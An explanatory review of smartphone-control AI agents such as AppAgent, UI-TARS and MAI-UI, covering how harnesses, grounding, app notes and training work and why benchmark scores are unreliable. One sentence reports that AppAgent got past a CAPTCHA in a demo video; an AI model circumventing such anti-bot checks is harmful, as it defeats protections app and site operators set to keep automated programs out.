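# AppAgent and related smartphone-control agents: how language models operate mobile apps and where their evaluations are unreliable

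## How a language model operates a phone

Smartphone-control agents are programs that carry out a person's request by reading the phone's screen and tapping, swiping and typing in its apps as the person would. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses each action. In most recent agents this is a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text as input. The model can't operate the phone directly, so a surrounding program, the harness, captures the screen, sends it to the model, passes the chosen action to the phone and enforces limits. "Agent" refers to the model and the harness together. Researchers rank agents by success rate, the share of attempts judged successful, which depends heavily on who or what does the judging.

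AppAgent, which the Chinese technology company Tencent introduced in December 2023, was an early example. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) contrasted it with assistants such as Siri, which work through function calls and access to the phone's back-end systems. To record $12.50 for lunch in an expense app, a Siri-style assistant would use the app's programming interface, a set of commands that the developers provide for other programs. It would send the amount and category in one command, and the app would store the record and return a confirmation. This is fast and exact, but it works only where the developers have written such a command and let the assistant use it. An agent that works through the screen needs nothing from the developers, so in principle it can use any app that a person can.

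The Tencent team also expected their approach to keep working after app updates and to protect privacy, since the agent needs no deep integration with the system. The privacy argument looks weak because the agent has to send the contents of the screen to a model, often on a remote server. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* that screenshots may contain private messages.

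### One request, step by step

The lunch expense example is similar to a task in AndroidWorld, a set of tests that a later section covers. In that task, the agent must enter expenses in Pro Expense, an Android app.

The phone starts on its home screen, and the harness takes a screenshot. On Android it usually does this through the Android Debug Bridge (adb), a command-line tool for controlling a phone from a computer. Programmers mostly use adb to install and debug their own apps. According to Google's Android Developers page *Android Debug Bridge (adb)*, scripts can also run its commands, including those that save an image of the display or open an app.

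The harness then sends the model a message containing the request, the current screen, a list of permitted actions and a summary of the steps so far. The model needs the summary because it retains nothing between calls. The permitted actions, called the action space, are few and the same for every app. They are typically tap, long press, swipe, type text, go back, and an action that ends the attempt.

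The model replies in text. In AppAgent, the reply gives the model's observations, its reasoning, an action, and a summary for the next round, in that order. For the lunch expense, the first action would be to find and open Pro Expense. The harness extracts the action from the reply and converts it into an adb command, such as `input tap` followed by two numbers for the position. The phone responds to this command as it would to a finger touching the screen.

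The harness has to wait before taking the next screenshot. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) explains that an action's effects on an Android screen can take some time to appear, so its program can wait until the display has settled. Without the pause, the model may receive a screenshot of a half-loaded page and tap on something that is about to move. Even with the pause, the model sees only still images, so it misses any confirmation message that appears and disappears between two screenshots.

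The model repeats this cycle for each action. It taps the button for a new expense, taps the name field, types "Lunch", taps the amount field and types 12.50. Pro Expense shows its categories in a row that scrolls sideways, with "Housing" and "Social" in view and "Food" beyond the edge, so the model must swipe the row before it can tap "Food". It then taps the save button and, once the new entry appears in the list, issues the action that ends the attempt. The task takes about ten cycles in all, with a chance of error in each.

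An attempt can also end when the agent reaches its step budget, the maximum number of actions the harness allows. Zhang and colleagues in Melbourne give the usual reasons for a budget, which are to limit the cost and to stop an agent stuck in a loop. Some harnesses also let the model declare a task infeasible, or return an answer when the request was a question.

### What the model receives

A harness can describe the screen to the model in two ways, and many harnesses use both.

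A language model can read the screen from a screenshot, which shows everything a person would see, including colours, icons, photographs and layout. The harness can take one in almost any app. But a screenshot contains only pixels, so it doesn't mark where a button begins and ends or which parts of the display respond to touch. It also leaves out anything off-screen, such as a "Food" category that hasn't been scrolled into view.

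The other is the accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on the screen. Android provides it for accessibility services, which present an app's content to users and operate apps on their behalf, according to Android Developers' *Principles for improving app accessibility (Views)*. The best known is TalkBack, which reads the screen aloud for people who are blind or have low vision. The tree lists each element's text or description, its type, the rectangle it occupies and whether a user can tap or scroll it. If the save button's rectangle runs from 60 to 1,020 pixels across and from 2,200 to 2,320 down, the model only has to name the button, and the harness can work out the centre, (540, 2,260), and tap there.

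The tree can mislead an agent because it contains what the app reports about itself, which may differ from what the app displays. Android Developers' *AccessibilityNodeInfo*, the technical reference for the tree's entries, warns that they may not correspond one-to-one to the app's own components. Android's standard buttons and text fields fill in their entries automatically, but developers must supply the information for components they build themselves, and often they don't. The difference is greatest where an app draws directly to the screen through Canvas or OpenGL, two of Android's drawing interfaces. By default, such components do not expose their position to accessibility services, according to Android Developers' guidance on custom components for Android TV. Drawing apps, many games and some map displays work this way. An agent that has only the tree may therefore receive a map full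 of pins as one unlabelled rectangle.

The tree can omit information in ordinary apps too. Zhang and colleagues in Melbourne found that the text version of Google Play Books left out the reader's progress through a book, which the screenshot showed. The tree may also list hidden or off-screen elements that the user can't tap at that moment. In either case, a model that works from the tree alone chooses actions based on a slightly inaccurate description of the screen.

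Sending both the screenshot and the element tree covers many of these gaps, but not all. If the harness can only tap elements in the tree, a model may identify the right button in the screenshot but have no way to press it.

### Grounding

To operate a phone, a language model must choose an action and then carry it out in the right place on the screen. *GPT-4V in Wonderland* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), one of the first studies of phone control with a vision-language model, separates these two problems. The model first decides on an action, such as "tap the Amazon icon in the third row". It must then convert that into a form a program can execute, such as a tap at 0.31 of the screen's width and 0.57 of its height. This conversion of an intended action into the right element or point on the screen is called grounding.

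The models of 2023 were much better at choosing what to tap than at converting that choice into screen coordinates. In early trials by Yan and colleagues, GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, could describe the right icon and roughly where it was, but it was bad at estimating numerical coordinates.

Part of the explanation is how these models process images. They cut a picture into small square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, together with a code for its place in the grid. For example, a screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels cut into patches 30 pixels wide becomes 2,880 patches, in 36 columns and 80 rows. To tap 523 pixels from the left edge, the model has to recognise that the target is in the eighteenth column, work out that this column starts at pixel 510, add 13, and write the digits 5, 2, 3. It has to learn the link between position codes and written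 numbers from training examples, and a general-purpose model of 2023 had probably seen few such examples.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* that this hidden conversion is the main bottleneck (a GUI, or graphical user interface, is the visual part of a program that people click and tap). They say it also tends to fail on screens larger than those in the training data, where the model must produce numbers it never learned to connect with a position. *GUI-Actor* (2025) identifies another mismatch, between fine-grained coordinates and the model's patch-by-patch processing of images.

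Wang and colleagues address this difficulty by inserting markers into the model's input, like the numbers along the edge of a map. Each marker pairs a position in the grid with its pixel value. If patches are *p* pixels wide and a marker stands at every *s*-th patch, the model can copy the pixel value from the nearest marker and add at most *s* × *p*, however large the screen is.

In 2023, agent builders had to work around models' difficulty in pointing to a place on the screen. AppAgent's harness, for instance, prints a number on each element in the screenshot so that the model can answer with a number. Many newer models are trained in grounding (locating elements on the screen) and give a point directly, but *ScreenHaystack* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) finds that they do so less reliably in some regions of the screen than in others.

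### Why Android, and why emulators

Most of this research uses Android, usually on emulators, which are simulated phones that run real Android software on a computer. The practical reasons, according to Rawles and colleagues, are that Android is the most widely used operating system in the world, has more than two million apps, and can be emulated on a laptop without special hardware. Android's tools matter at least as much, because adb lets a harness take screenshots, press buttons and install apps without any help from the app's makers. Apple's iOS restricts access to on-screen elements more tightly and typically allows it only for testing.

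Emulators also make it easier to run the same test many times. Android Developers' *Run apps on the Android Emulator* describes each virtual phone as an independent device with its own private storage, so one experiment need not disturb another. The emulator can start from a snapshot, a saved copy of the phone's state.

An emulator also lets researchers read the data that apps store. Many Android apps keep their records in a small database on the phone, and reading it through adb requires root access, the administrator rights that owners of ordinary phones don't normally have. An emulator can provide root access, so a researcher can open the expense app's database and check whether the lunch was recorded, without relying on what the screen shows.

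### What a test needs

Each test of an agent starts from a particular app state, which is everything the apps and the phone have stored, including files, databases, settings, log-ins and caches. If one attempt leaves a lunch expense behind, the next starts under different conditions. Careful researchers therefore set the state before each attempt, perhaps including a few unrelated expenses for realism, and remove what the attempt left behind afterwards.

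It also needs an instruction precise enough to have a right answer. "Record my lunch" is too vague unless the agent can find out the amount and the category. It needs a limit too, normally the step budget, because a run that never ends produces no result.

Finally, the attempt has to be judged a success or failure, and the agent's own report that it has finished is not enough. In the Melbourne study, the component that reviewed the agent's progress sometimes marked failed runs as successful, and the researchers had to check the outcomes by hand. Two kinds of outside scorer are common.

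A checker is a program that inspects the phone's state. For the lunch expense, it would query the database for a row with the right name, amount and category. It takes very little compute to run and always returns the same result for the same state. However, someone has to write a checker for each task, and it can only check data it can access. Many commercial apps keep their records on company servers that a researcher's program cannot access.

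A judge is a person or a model that decides whether an attempt succeeded, using screenshots or the trajectory, which is the full record of screens and actions. Judges can score attempts in almost any app, but Rawles and colleagues object that human judges scale poorly and model judges are not fully reliable.

Both kinds of scorer produce false positives, where a failed attempt is counted as a success, and false negatives, where a successful attempt is counted as a failure. A judge might give a false positive because it sees "Lunch $12.50" in the list but misses that the agent filed it under "Housing". A checker that accepts only "Lunch" gives a false negative when the agent types "lunch".

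The effect on a score follows from simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the true success rate, *a* the share of failed attempts that the scorer passes, and *b* the share of successful attempts that it rejects. The measured success rate is then

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

If, for example, the error rates *a* and *b* are both 10%, an agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time scores 82%, and one that succeeds 10% of the time scores 18%. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 50%, because the errors cancel. When the error rates are the same for every agent, the scores move closer together but the ranking stays correct.

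Scoring errors do more damage when they differ between agents. Suppose a scorer accepts every true success. One agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, and the scorer rejects all of its failures. Another succeeds on 55%, but the scorer accepts a fifth of its failures, perhaps because that agent tends to stop on a convincing final screen. The first agent scores 60% and the second 64%, so the worse agent ranks higher.

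## AppAgent: its design and its 2023 test

AppAgent numbers the elements on the screen and keeps notes on each app. Before working for the user, the agent practises in the app or watches a person use it, and writes down what each button does. Zhang and colleagues at Tencent tested the numbering and the notes separately, so their results give some idea of how much each contributed. They left out several details needed to judge the scores.

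### Numbered elements and six commands

At each step, the harness collects a screenshot of the phone and an XML file containing Android's accessibility tree. It finds the interactive elements in this file and prints a semi-transparent number over each one in the screenshot.

These numbers apply to only one screen. The save button may be number 5 now and number 9 after the page scrolls, so the harness uses the button's resource ID to keep notes about it. A resource ID is a name that an app's developers can give an element in their code. If an element has none, the harness combines its class (such as button or text field), size and content into an identifier.

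The combined name changes whenever the content does. A tab that reads "Inbox 3" today and "Inbox 4" tomorrow would count as two elements, and AppAgent would not apply its notes on one to the other. An app update that renames or resizes elements would cause the same problem. AppAgent could still tap the new buttons, but it might be unable to use some of its notes.

The model has six commands:

| Command | Effect |
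|---|---|
| `tap(5)` | Taps element 5 |
| `long_press(5)` | Presses element 5 for one second |
| `swipe(21, "up", "medium")` | Swipes on element 21 in one of four directions, over a short, medium or long distance |
| `text("Lunch")` | Enters the text in one go when the on-screen keyboard is visible |
| `back()` | Returns to the previous page |
| `exit()` | Ends the attempt |

None of them requires a coordinate. The text command also saves steps, since typing "Lunch" on the on-screen keyboard would take five taps.

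Because of this simplicity, the model can't make two-finger gestures, such as pinching to zoom a map, although Google Maps was one of the test apps. It also can't tap anything that is missing from the XML file. *AppAgent v2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a successor that shares some of the original authors, identifies this dependence on the XML file as AppAgent's weakness and gives video players and games as examples. The original team partly addressed the problem on 2 January 2024 by adding an optional grid that lets the model tap or swipe anywhere on the screen. They had already published their results, so the scores below were obtained without the grid.

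The printed numbers can cause mistakes. Li and colleagues report that their own agent, which uses the same kind of label, can confuse the labels with numbers in the app. AppAgent's test included Android's Clock app, which mostly displays digits.

### How the agent builds its notes

In the exploration phase, the agent tries to complete a task by trial and error. After each action on a screen element, the model compares the screenshots from before and after and writes a short description of what the action did to the element. If the agent acts on the same element again, the model uses the new result to revise the description. When the agent lands on a page that has little to do with the app's main purpose, such as an advertisement, it goes back instead of exploring further. Exploration ends when the agent completes the task or, in the test, after 40 steps.

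Giving the agent a task limits how much of an app it explores. If every page had 15 buttons, a program that pressed them all would open 15 pages one tap away, 225 two taps away and 3,375 three taps away. An agent with a task follows only a few of these paths, and the model's general knowledge of apps (for example, that a cog usually means settings) helps it choose them. As a result, its notes cover little beyond what the task needed.

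Li and colleagues' instructions to the model for writing a note include a sample: "Tapping this area will navigate the user to the chat window". The wording is general on purpose. It names no contact and no label number, so it stays true for every chat in the list. An entry for the category row in the expense app from the previous section might look like this:

```
element:  category_row
tap:      Tapping an item in this area sets the category of the expense.
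swipe:    Swiping this area sideways brings further categories into view.
```

The line about swiping is useful because a screenshot shows only the categories in view.

In the other form of exploration, a person uses the app and the agent takes notes. According to the instructions Zhang and colleagues published with their code, the harness displays the numbered screenshot, and the person enters at the computer which command to apply to which element, then types "stop" to end the demonstration. The model writes notes only on the elements the person used. The Tencent team considers this method often more effective than trial and error, especially for functions that are hard to find. The agent avoids most wrong turns, but it also has no notes on where they lead.

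Exploration costs money as well as time. According to the same instructions, one exchange with the model costs about $0.03. If each step takes one request to choose the action and another to compare the screenshots, a 40-step exploration costs about $2.40. The team also advise users to read the entries and correct the wrong ones by hand. This is sensible because the model will read an entry again every time the agent returns to that element, so a wrong entry does more harm than a single wrong tap.

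### Using the notes

In the deployment phase, the user gives the agent a task, and the harness runs the cycle of screenshot, message and action from the previous section. The only addition is that, at each step, the harness looks up the notes on the elements on the current screen and includes them in the message, so the model doesn't have to read notes on the rest of the app.

In the lunch expense example, once the agent has filled in the name and the amount, the model describes the screen as an expense form with "Housing" and "Social" visible in the category row. It then reasons that "Food" is probably further along, since the note on this row mentions more categories. If the row is number 8, its action is `swipe(8, "left", "medium")`. Finally, it writes a summary for the next round, saying that the name and amount are filled in and that it is looking for the category.

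The model stays the same throughout. Training a model to use phones would have required a large collection of recorded app use, which the Tencent team considered too hard to gather, so they kept everything the agent learns in text notes. A person can therefore write the notes too, and the team did so for the test to find out how well the agent would do with good ones.

### The test and its results

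Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 tasks for ten apps: Google Maps, Twitter, Telegram, YouTube, Spotify, Yelp, Gmail, the shopping app Temu, Clock and the photo editor Adobe Lightroom. They used a preview version of GPT-4V and counted a task as failed if the agent hadn't finished it within ten steps. The lunch expense takes about ten steps, so most of these tasks must have been shorter.

Zhang and colleagues left Lightroom out of the main results because it was unclear when a photo edit counted as complete. This left 45 tasks in nine apps, which they ran with five versions of the agent. One version had to write raw screen coordinates. The other four used the numbered elements and had either no notes, notes from the agent's own exploration, notes from demonstrations, or notes written by people. The table gives their published scores, together with the number of tasks each score corresponds to and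 a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method), which is roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result.

| Version | Success rate | Tasks solved, of 45 | 95% interval | Average reward | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates, no notes | 2.2% | 1 | 0–12% | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Numbered elements, no notes | 48.9% | 22 | 35–63% | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Notes from self-exploration | 73.3% | 33 | 59–84% | 5.1 | 4.4 |
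| Notes from demonstrations | 84.4% | 38 | 71–92% | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Hand-written notes | 95.6% | 43 | 85–99% | 5.5 | 5.5 |

AppAgent's scores date from 2023, but readers may think they are newer because the paper, which the team posted on 21 December 2023, later appeared at CHI 2025, the leading academic conference on how people and computers interact. The scores also depend on the model as much as on the design. When the team added Alibaba's qwen-vl-max as a free alternative in February 2024, they warned that it did worse than GPT-4 but gave no figures.

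The clearest result is that the model completed 22 tasks when it could name a number, but only 1 when it had to write coordinates. That gap is too large to plausibly be luck, and Yan and colleagues also had trouble with GPT-4V's coordinates. The result depends on the apps, though, because numbering works where the XML file lists the buttons, which it mostly does in the popular apps the team chose. It is also weak evidence about newer models trained in grounding.

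With hand-written notes, the agent solved 43 tasks, 21 more than with none. Zhang and colleagues treat this as the best result notes can achieve, which seems reasonable. They describe the notes the agent made itself, from demonstrations or its own exploration, as on a par with the hand-written ones. That is defensible for the notes from demonstrations but generous for those from exploration, because the agent failed 12 tasks with those and only 2 with the hand-written ones.

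The average-steps column can't be used to compare efficiency because it covers only successful attempts, so each figure describes a different set of tasks. A version that solves only the easy tasks will tend to have a low average. The 4.0 for raw coordinates comes from a single task.

### Did demonstrations beat self-exploration?

The paper ranks demonstrations ahead of self-exploration because of a five-task difference. The intervals, 59–84% for self-exploration and 71–92% for demonstrations, overlap over most of their length. This overlap alone doesn't show whether the difference is real, because both versions attempted the same 45 tasks and a task-by-task comparison is more sensitive. That comparison depends only on the tasks where one version succeeded and the other failed.

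Zhang and colleagues don't give results for individual tasks, but the evidence for demonstrations would be strongest if the agent with demonstrations solved all 33 tasks that the other agent solved, and five more. If the two kinds of notes were equally good, each task that only one agent solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either, and the chance of the same agent solving all five would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. Any other pattern is weaker evidence. For example, if one agent alone solved six tasks and the other alone solved one, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be 12.5%.

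By contrast, the increase from 22 tasks completed without notes to 33 with self-made notes is probably real. By a standard test of two proportions, a gap that large would occur only about 2% of the time if notes made no difference.

These calculations treat the 45 tasks as independent, but they weren't quite independent because each app had about five tasks. An agent that misunderstands Yelp's menus, for example, is likely to fail several Yelp tasks. If the outcomes within an app had a correlation of 0.2, the 45 tasks would provide only as much information as 25 independent ones, and the true intervals would be about a third wider.

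The two methods rank in the opposite order on the team's second measure, a reward that gives partial credit. For each task, the team scored the app's pages, with higher scores for pages closer to the goal, and an agent that failed still received the score of the page where it stopped. Self-exploration earned 5.1 on average and demonstrations 4.7.

The two measures can be reconciled if every completed task earned the same reward. That reward would be about 5.5, because the agent with hand-written notes averaged 5.5 and completed nearly every task. The 12 failures after self-exploration would then have earned about 4 points each, and the 7 failures after demonstrations less than 1. This would mean that the agent came close to the goal when it failed after self-exploration but went wrong early when it failed after demonstrations, perhaps because the notes from demonstrations covered only the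 path that the person took. But the team don't state the scale of the reward, and it may have differed from task to task, so this is only one possible explanation.

### Who judged, how often, and on which tasks

Zhang and colleagues define success as completing the task within ten steps, but they don't report who or what judged completion. A researcher may have watched the screen, or the harness may have counted every attempt that the model ended with `exit()`. These methods could give very different results. Suppose the agent with its own notes solved 29 tasks and failed 16. A scorer that accepted a quarter of the failures would have reported 33 successes, the published figure. Nobody has measured the actual scoring error.

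The team doesn't report the number of runs either, but they very probably scored one attempt per task. All five scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 45. If the team had averaged three runs per task, the scores would be multiples of 1/135, and the chance of all five being whole forty-fifths would be only 1 in 243. GPT-4 can give different answers to the same request, so with a single attempt, a task that the agent solves half the time counts as either a full success or a full failure.

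Repeating the runs would have cost little in model fees. At $0.03 a request, 45 tasks of at most ten steps cost no more than $13.50 for each version of the agent. Labour was probably the larger burden, since somebody had to reset nine live apps each time. OpenAI also limited how often a user could send requests.

The most important missing detail is which tasks the agent used for exploration. In the published code, the agent explores by attempting the task it has been given. That is sensible preparation for someone who wants it to do the same job every week, but in a test it changes what the score means. If the agent explored on the test tasks, 73.3% is its success rate on a second try, using notes from a first try of up to 40 steps, four times the limit in the test. If it explored on other tasks in the same apps, the figure measures whether notes from one task help with another, which is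 the more interesting ability and the one that "learning to use an app" suggests.

In the instructions with the code, the team asks users to demonstrate "a similar task". This suggests that the demonstrations in the experiment also used different tasks from the test, but the paper doesn't make clear what the team did. The hand-written notes raise the same doubt, since an author who knew the test tasks could have described exactly the buttons they required. That matters less because the team presented the version with those notes as an upper limit. The team also doesn't report whether it corrected the agent's own notes before the test, as it advises users to do.

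The team released the test tasks on 31 January 2024, and Li and colleagues tested their own agent on them later that year. The AppAgent scores they list for comparison match the 2023 scores to the last decimal, so Li and colleagues evidently copied them. The match therefore doesn't confirm the original results.

Zhang and colleagues' project page also has videos of AppAgent using Gmail, X and Lightroom. In one, it gets past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites and apps use to keep programs out. The videos are good evidence that the agent completed these tasks once, but they don't show how many attempts it took.

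### Editing photographs in Lightroom

The team tested the agent on Lightroom separately, through a user study. They prepared five photographs with visible faults, such as low contrast or overexposure, and told each version of the agent to "fix this image until it looks good to you", without saying what was wrong. People then ranked the edited pictures from best to worst.

Three versions took part, all with numbered elements:

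| Version | Average rank (1 is best, 3 is worst) | Average number of editing tools used |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 2.30 | 2.4 |
| Notes from demonstrations | 1.95 | 5.8 |
| Hand-written notes | 1.75 | 4.0 |

The team left out the self-exploration version, so the study can't compare the two ways of learning. They conclude that the agent with notes does consistently better than the agent without. The order of the ranks fits that, but the differences are small. Random ranking would have given every version an average of 2.0, and the version with demonstrations came within 0.05 of that.

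Zhang and colleagues don't report how many people ranked the photographs, which makes it hard to judge how reliable the average ranks are. All three averages are multiples of 0.05, which would fit four, eight or twelve people each ranking all five photographs. If there were four, they gave only 20 rankings, and random choices would produce a gap as large as the one between no notes and demonstrations about three times in ten. The wider gap between no notes and hand-written notes would occur by chance about one time in ten.

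With the notes, the agent tried about twice as many of Lightroom's tools, as one would expect if the model hadn't known what they were for. Using more tools didn't guarantee a better picture, since the agent with demonstrations used the most and still ranked behind the one with hand-written notes.

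## How later agents differ from AppAgent

AppAgent used Android's XML file to find buttons and written notes to know what each one did, and it called a large model for every tap. Later agents have changed all three. Some developers improved the tools around the model. Others trained models specifically to operate screens or split the work among several models, partly because calling a large one at every step is slow and expensive.

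### Finding buttons in the picture

*Mobile-Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does not use the XML file, because an agent may not have permission to read it. Mobile-Agent sends GPT-4V a screenshot without numbered labels. GPT-4V names its target in words, and other programs locate it on the screen.

If the target has a label, such as "Food", the harness looks for it with optical character recognition (OCR), which reads the text in an image. If the word appears once, the harness taps its centre. If it appears a few times, the harness crops each occurrence with some of its surroundings and asks GPT-4V to choose among the crops. If the word is missing or appears too often, GPT-4V has to pick another target. If the target is an icon, GPT-4V describes its colour, shape and rough position, a detection model marks everything that looks like an icon, and CLIP, a model that measures how well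 a picture fits a description, selects the closest match.

Mobile-Agent, which relies on screenshots alone, completed 28 of the 33 instructions that the Alibaba team wrote for it, using about a fifth more steps than a person did. Agents that rely only on screenshots can waste steps tapping on decorative parts of the screen, so Li and colleagues made AppAgent v2 first read the XML file that lists the screen's elements. Its harness runs OCR and an icon detector only when no element in the file can perform the needed action, and then numbers whatever they find.

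AppAgent v2 also reorganised the notes. AppAgent could find a note only by its element's identifier, whereas v2 also stores the element's text, appearance, position and function. It converts each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and fetches the notes closest to what is on the screen. If a tab changes from "Inbox 3" to "Inbox 4", AppAgent would no longer find its notes, but v2 should.

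It is hard to tell how much either change helped. On AppAgent's 45 tasks, which span nine apps, v2 solved 38 with notes from its own exploration and 42 with notes from demonstrations, while AppAgent solved 33 and 38. Luck could explain these gaps, and the AppAgent scores were about eight months old by then. Most buttons in these apps are listed in the XML file, so the apps are a poor test of the fallback.

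### Turning repeated steps into shortcuts

Even with good notes, AppAgent calls the model for every tap, including routine ones. *AppAgentX* (Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove some of these calls. It records a task as a chain of pages, with the element that led from each page to the next. Afterwards, the model looks through the chain for sequences that the agent could repeat automatically. For example, an agent nearly always searches by tapping the search box, typing and tapping the search button. The model saves such a sequence as a shortcut, with a description of when to use it.

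When the agent reaches a screen, the harness compares pictures of the screen's elements with the stored ones. If an element matches one that belongs to a shortcut, the model decides whether the shortcut suits the request and fills in details such as the search term. The harness then carries out the whole sequence. For the lunch expense, a single shortcut could open the form and enter the name and amount. Choosing the category would be harder because "Food" may not be in view. If a shortcut fails, the agent goes back to ordinary taps.

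Jiang and colleagues ran AppAgent's benchmark five times with GPT-4o. Shortcuts reduced the average number of steps per task from 9.1 to 5.7 and the time per step from 23 seconds to 16, so a task took about 91 seconds instead of 209. The count presumably treats a shortcut as one step, since the phone still needs the same taps. The success rate barely changed, from 70.8% to 71.4%.

On AndroidWorld, AppAgentX solved 62.5% of tasks and AppAgent solved 41.7%. Shortcuts may not explain the difference, since AppAgentX also finds elements differently, using a program that labels them from the screenshot. Jiang and colleagues don't say whether the shortcuts came from earlier runs of the test tasks, and the same uncertainty applies to AppAgent's exploration.

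### Training models to operate the screen

The agents described so far use general-purpose models without further training. In *UI-TARS*, Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that such systems depend too much on workflows that experts design by hand, and tend to fail on unfamiliar tasks. They propose a single model that takes screenshots and returns actions with screen coordinates. The team, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, built UI-TARS by further training Alibaba's Qwen2-VL.

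The main training method is imitation. The developers collect recordings of people or agents completing tasks and split them into steps. They then train the model to produce the recorded action given the request, the history and the current screen. One example might pair an expense form showing "Housing" and "Social" with a swipe along the category row. The model keeps what it learns about such rows in its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so it can apply it in any app without notes.

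UI-TARS also learned grounding separately, from millions of screen elements paired with descriptions and coordinates. It gives positions as fractions of the screen's size, so they work on any phone.

Qin and colleagues wanted UI-TARS to reason before acting, but recordings show what people did and not why. They first had a model write a reason for each recorded action. Because that model was given the action, its reasons could be justifications written to fit it. In a second round, an early version of UI-TARS wrote a reason and chose an action without being given the recorded one, and the team kept only the attempts where the two actions matched.

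If a model trained by imitation gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a ten-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Most recordings contain no mistakes, so the model has rarely seen the screen that follows a mistake and may not know how to recover.

Qin and colleagues let UI-TARS attempt tasks on hundreds of virtual PCs and had annotators correct its errors. The annotators also wrote the step that should follow an error. For example, if the agent closed a web page instead of bookmarking it, the next step was to reopen the page.

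Training on the corrections alone ignores the mistakes themselves. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both. Let *g* be the corrected action, *b* the mistake, π the probability that the model now gives an action in that situation, and π₀ the probability it gave before this stage. Training then minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(*g*)/π₀(*g*)) − log(π(*b*)/π₀(*b*)) ] )

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that controls how far the model moves from its earlier version. At the start both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the correction and halves that of the mistake, then with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

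The largest UI-TARS model scored 46.6% on AndroidWorld, against 34.5% for GPT-4o. The team tested the DPO version only on desktop computers, so the phone score comes from imitation training, including on the corrected steps, and is not evidence that DPO helps on phones.

#### Learning from attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the actions from its successful attempts more likely. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Alibaba models trained with both this method and imitation. Up to 512 emulators ran at once. After each attempt, a checker awards 1 for success and 0 for failure. Where a checker would take too much work to write, a model judges the attempt instead. The agent loses some reward if it keeps repeating the same actions.

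The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and the training compares them with one another. It computes an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed and none is penalised, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training raises the probability of the actions in the successful attempts and lowers it for those in the failed ones, with limits on how much one round can change. When all 16 attempts fail, they are equally bad and the model learns nothing from comparing them, so Zhou and colleagues add successful attempts they saved earlier. They also choose harder tasks as the model improves.

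Increasing the number of emulators from 32 to 512 added 5.2 points to the success rate, and raising the step budget in training from 15 to 50 added 4.3. The largest model reached 76.7% on AndroidWorld, and the smallest, which can run on the phone itself, reached 49.1%.

The combined scores from the checkers and the judge agreed with human annotators 83% of the time. Scoring errors do more harm in training than in a test, because marking a failed attempt as a success makes the agent more likely to fail the same way again.

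The small model can also work with a large one on a remote server. The small model operates the phone and checks every few steps whether the attempt is still on course. If it isn't, and the screens contain no sensitive data, the large model takes over with a summary of what went wrong. This improved the small model's results by 33% and cut calls to the remote model by more than 40%. It also reduces the privacy problem of sending every screenshot to a server, but the weaker model has to continue alone when the data is sensitive.

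Emulators leave out pop-ups, CAPTCHAs, unreliable networks and much else that happens on real phones. The same team therefore trained MAI-UI's successor partly on more than 100 physical phones with over 150 apps, as *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes. The report also compares the new model with general-purpose models from other companies:

| Model | MobileWorld (emulator) | MobileWorld-Real (physical phones) |
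|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent | 82.1% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 70.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 67.5% | 84.7% |

MAI-UI had scored 41.7% on MobileWorld seven months earlier. The specialised model's lead over the general ones is smaller on physical phones. Part of that lead may come from familiarity, since Alibaba built the physical-phone test and used its fleet of phones for both training and evaluation.

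Developers can also put a trained model inside a larger framework. According to *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026), Mobile-Agent-v3, a 2025 successor to Mobile-Agent, does this with a model called GUI-Owl. The paper lists AndroidWorld scores of 73.3% for the framework and 66.4% for a 7-billion-parameter GUI-Owl alone. The framework may have used a larger version of the model, so the gap doesn't measure what the framework adds.

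### Dividing the work among several agents

Favreau and colleagues' system, Minitap, uses general-purpose models without further training, unlike UI-TARS. It divides the work among five agents so that no model has to handle the plan, the log and the screen in one growing conversation.

A planner splits the request into subgoals, such as opening Pro Expense, filling in the form and saving it. An orchestrator tracks which subgoals are finished. Before each step, a state reader collects the screenshot and the accessibility tree, usually without calling a model. The decision agent then chooses an action, and an executor turns it into commands for the phone. If a subgoal fails, the planner makes a new plan.

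Minitap adds three checks, including one on typed text. After typing, the harness reads the text field back from the phone and compares it with the intended text. If an amount field contains 1250 instead of 12.50, for example, the decision agent gets a message that the two don't match. The harness found 14 mismatches in 387 comparisons, but the agent then entered the right text in only 2 of those 14 cases.

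A loop detector treats the agent as stuck if it repeats the same action on the same screen three times within 12 steps, takes three actions in a row that change nothing, or spends eight steps on at most two screens. The detector first warns the decision agent. If it triggers again before the agent reaches a new screen, the subgoal counts as failed.

When the plan is complete, a goal check compares every part of the request with the current state of the phone. For example, an expense that the agent has typed but not saved counts as missing, and the planner has to address it. This can happen at most twice per task.

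The team designed these checks after studying why a single agent failed. When they repeated the analysis on 105 failed attempts, they found that the agent got stuck in a loop in 20, lost track of its progress in 10, and made typing errors in 9. The largest group, 31 failures, came from misreading the screen or tapping the wrong place, which none of the three checks directly prevents. But that agent worked without screenshots, so it would have made more of these errors than Minitap does.

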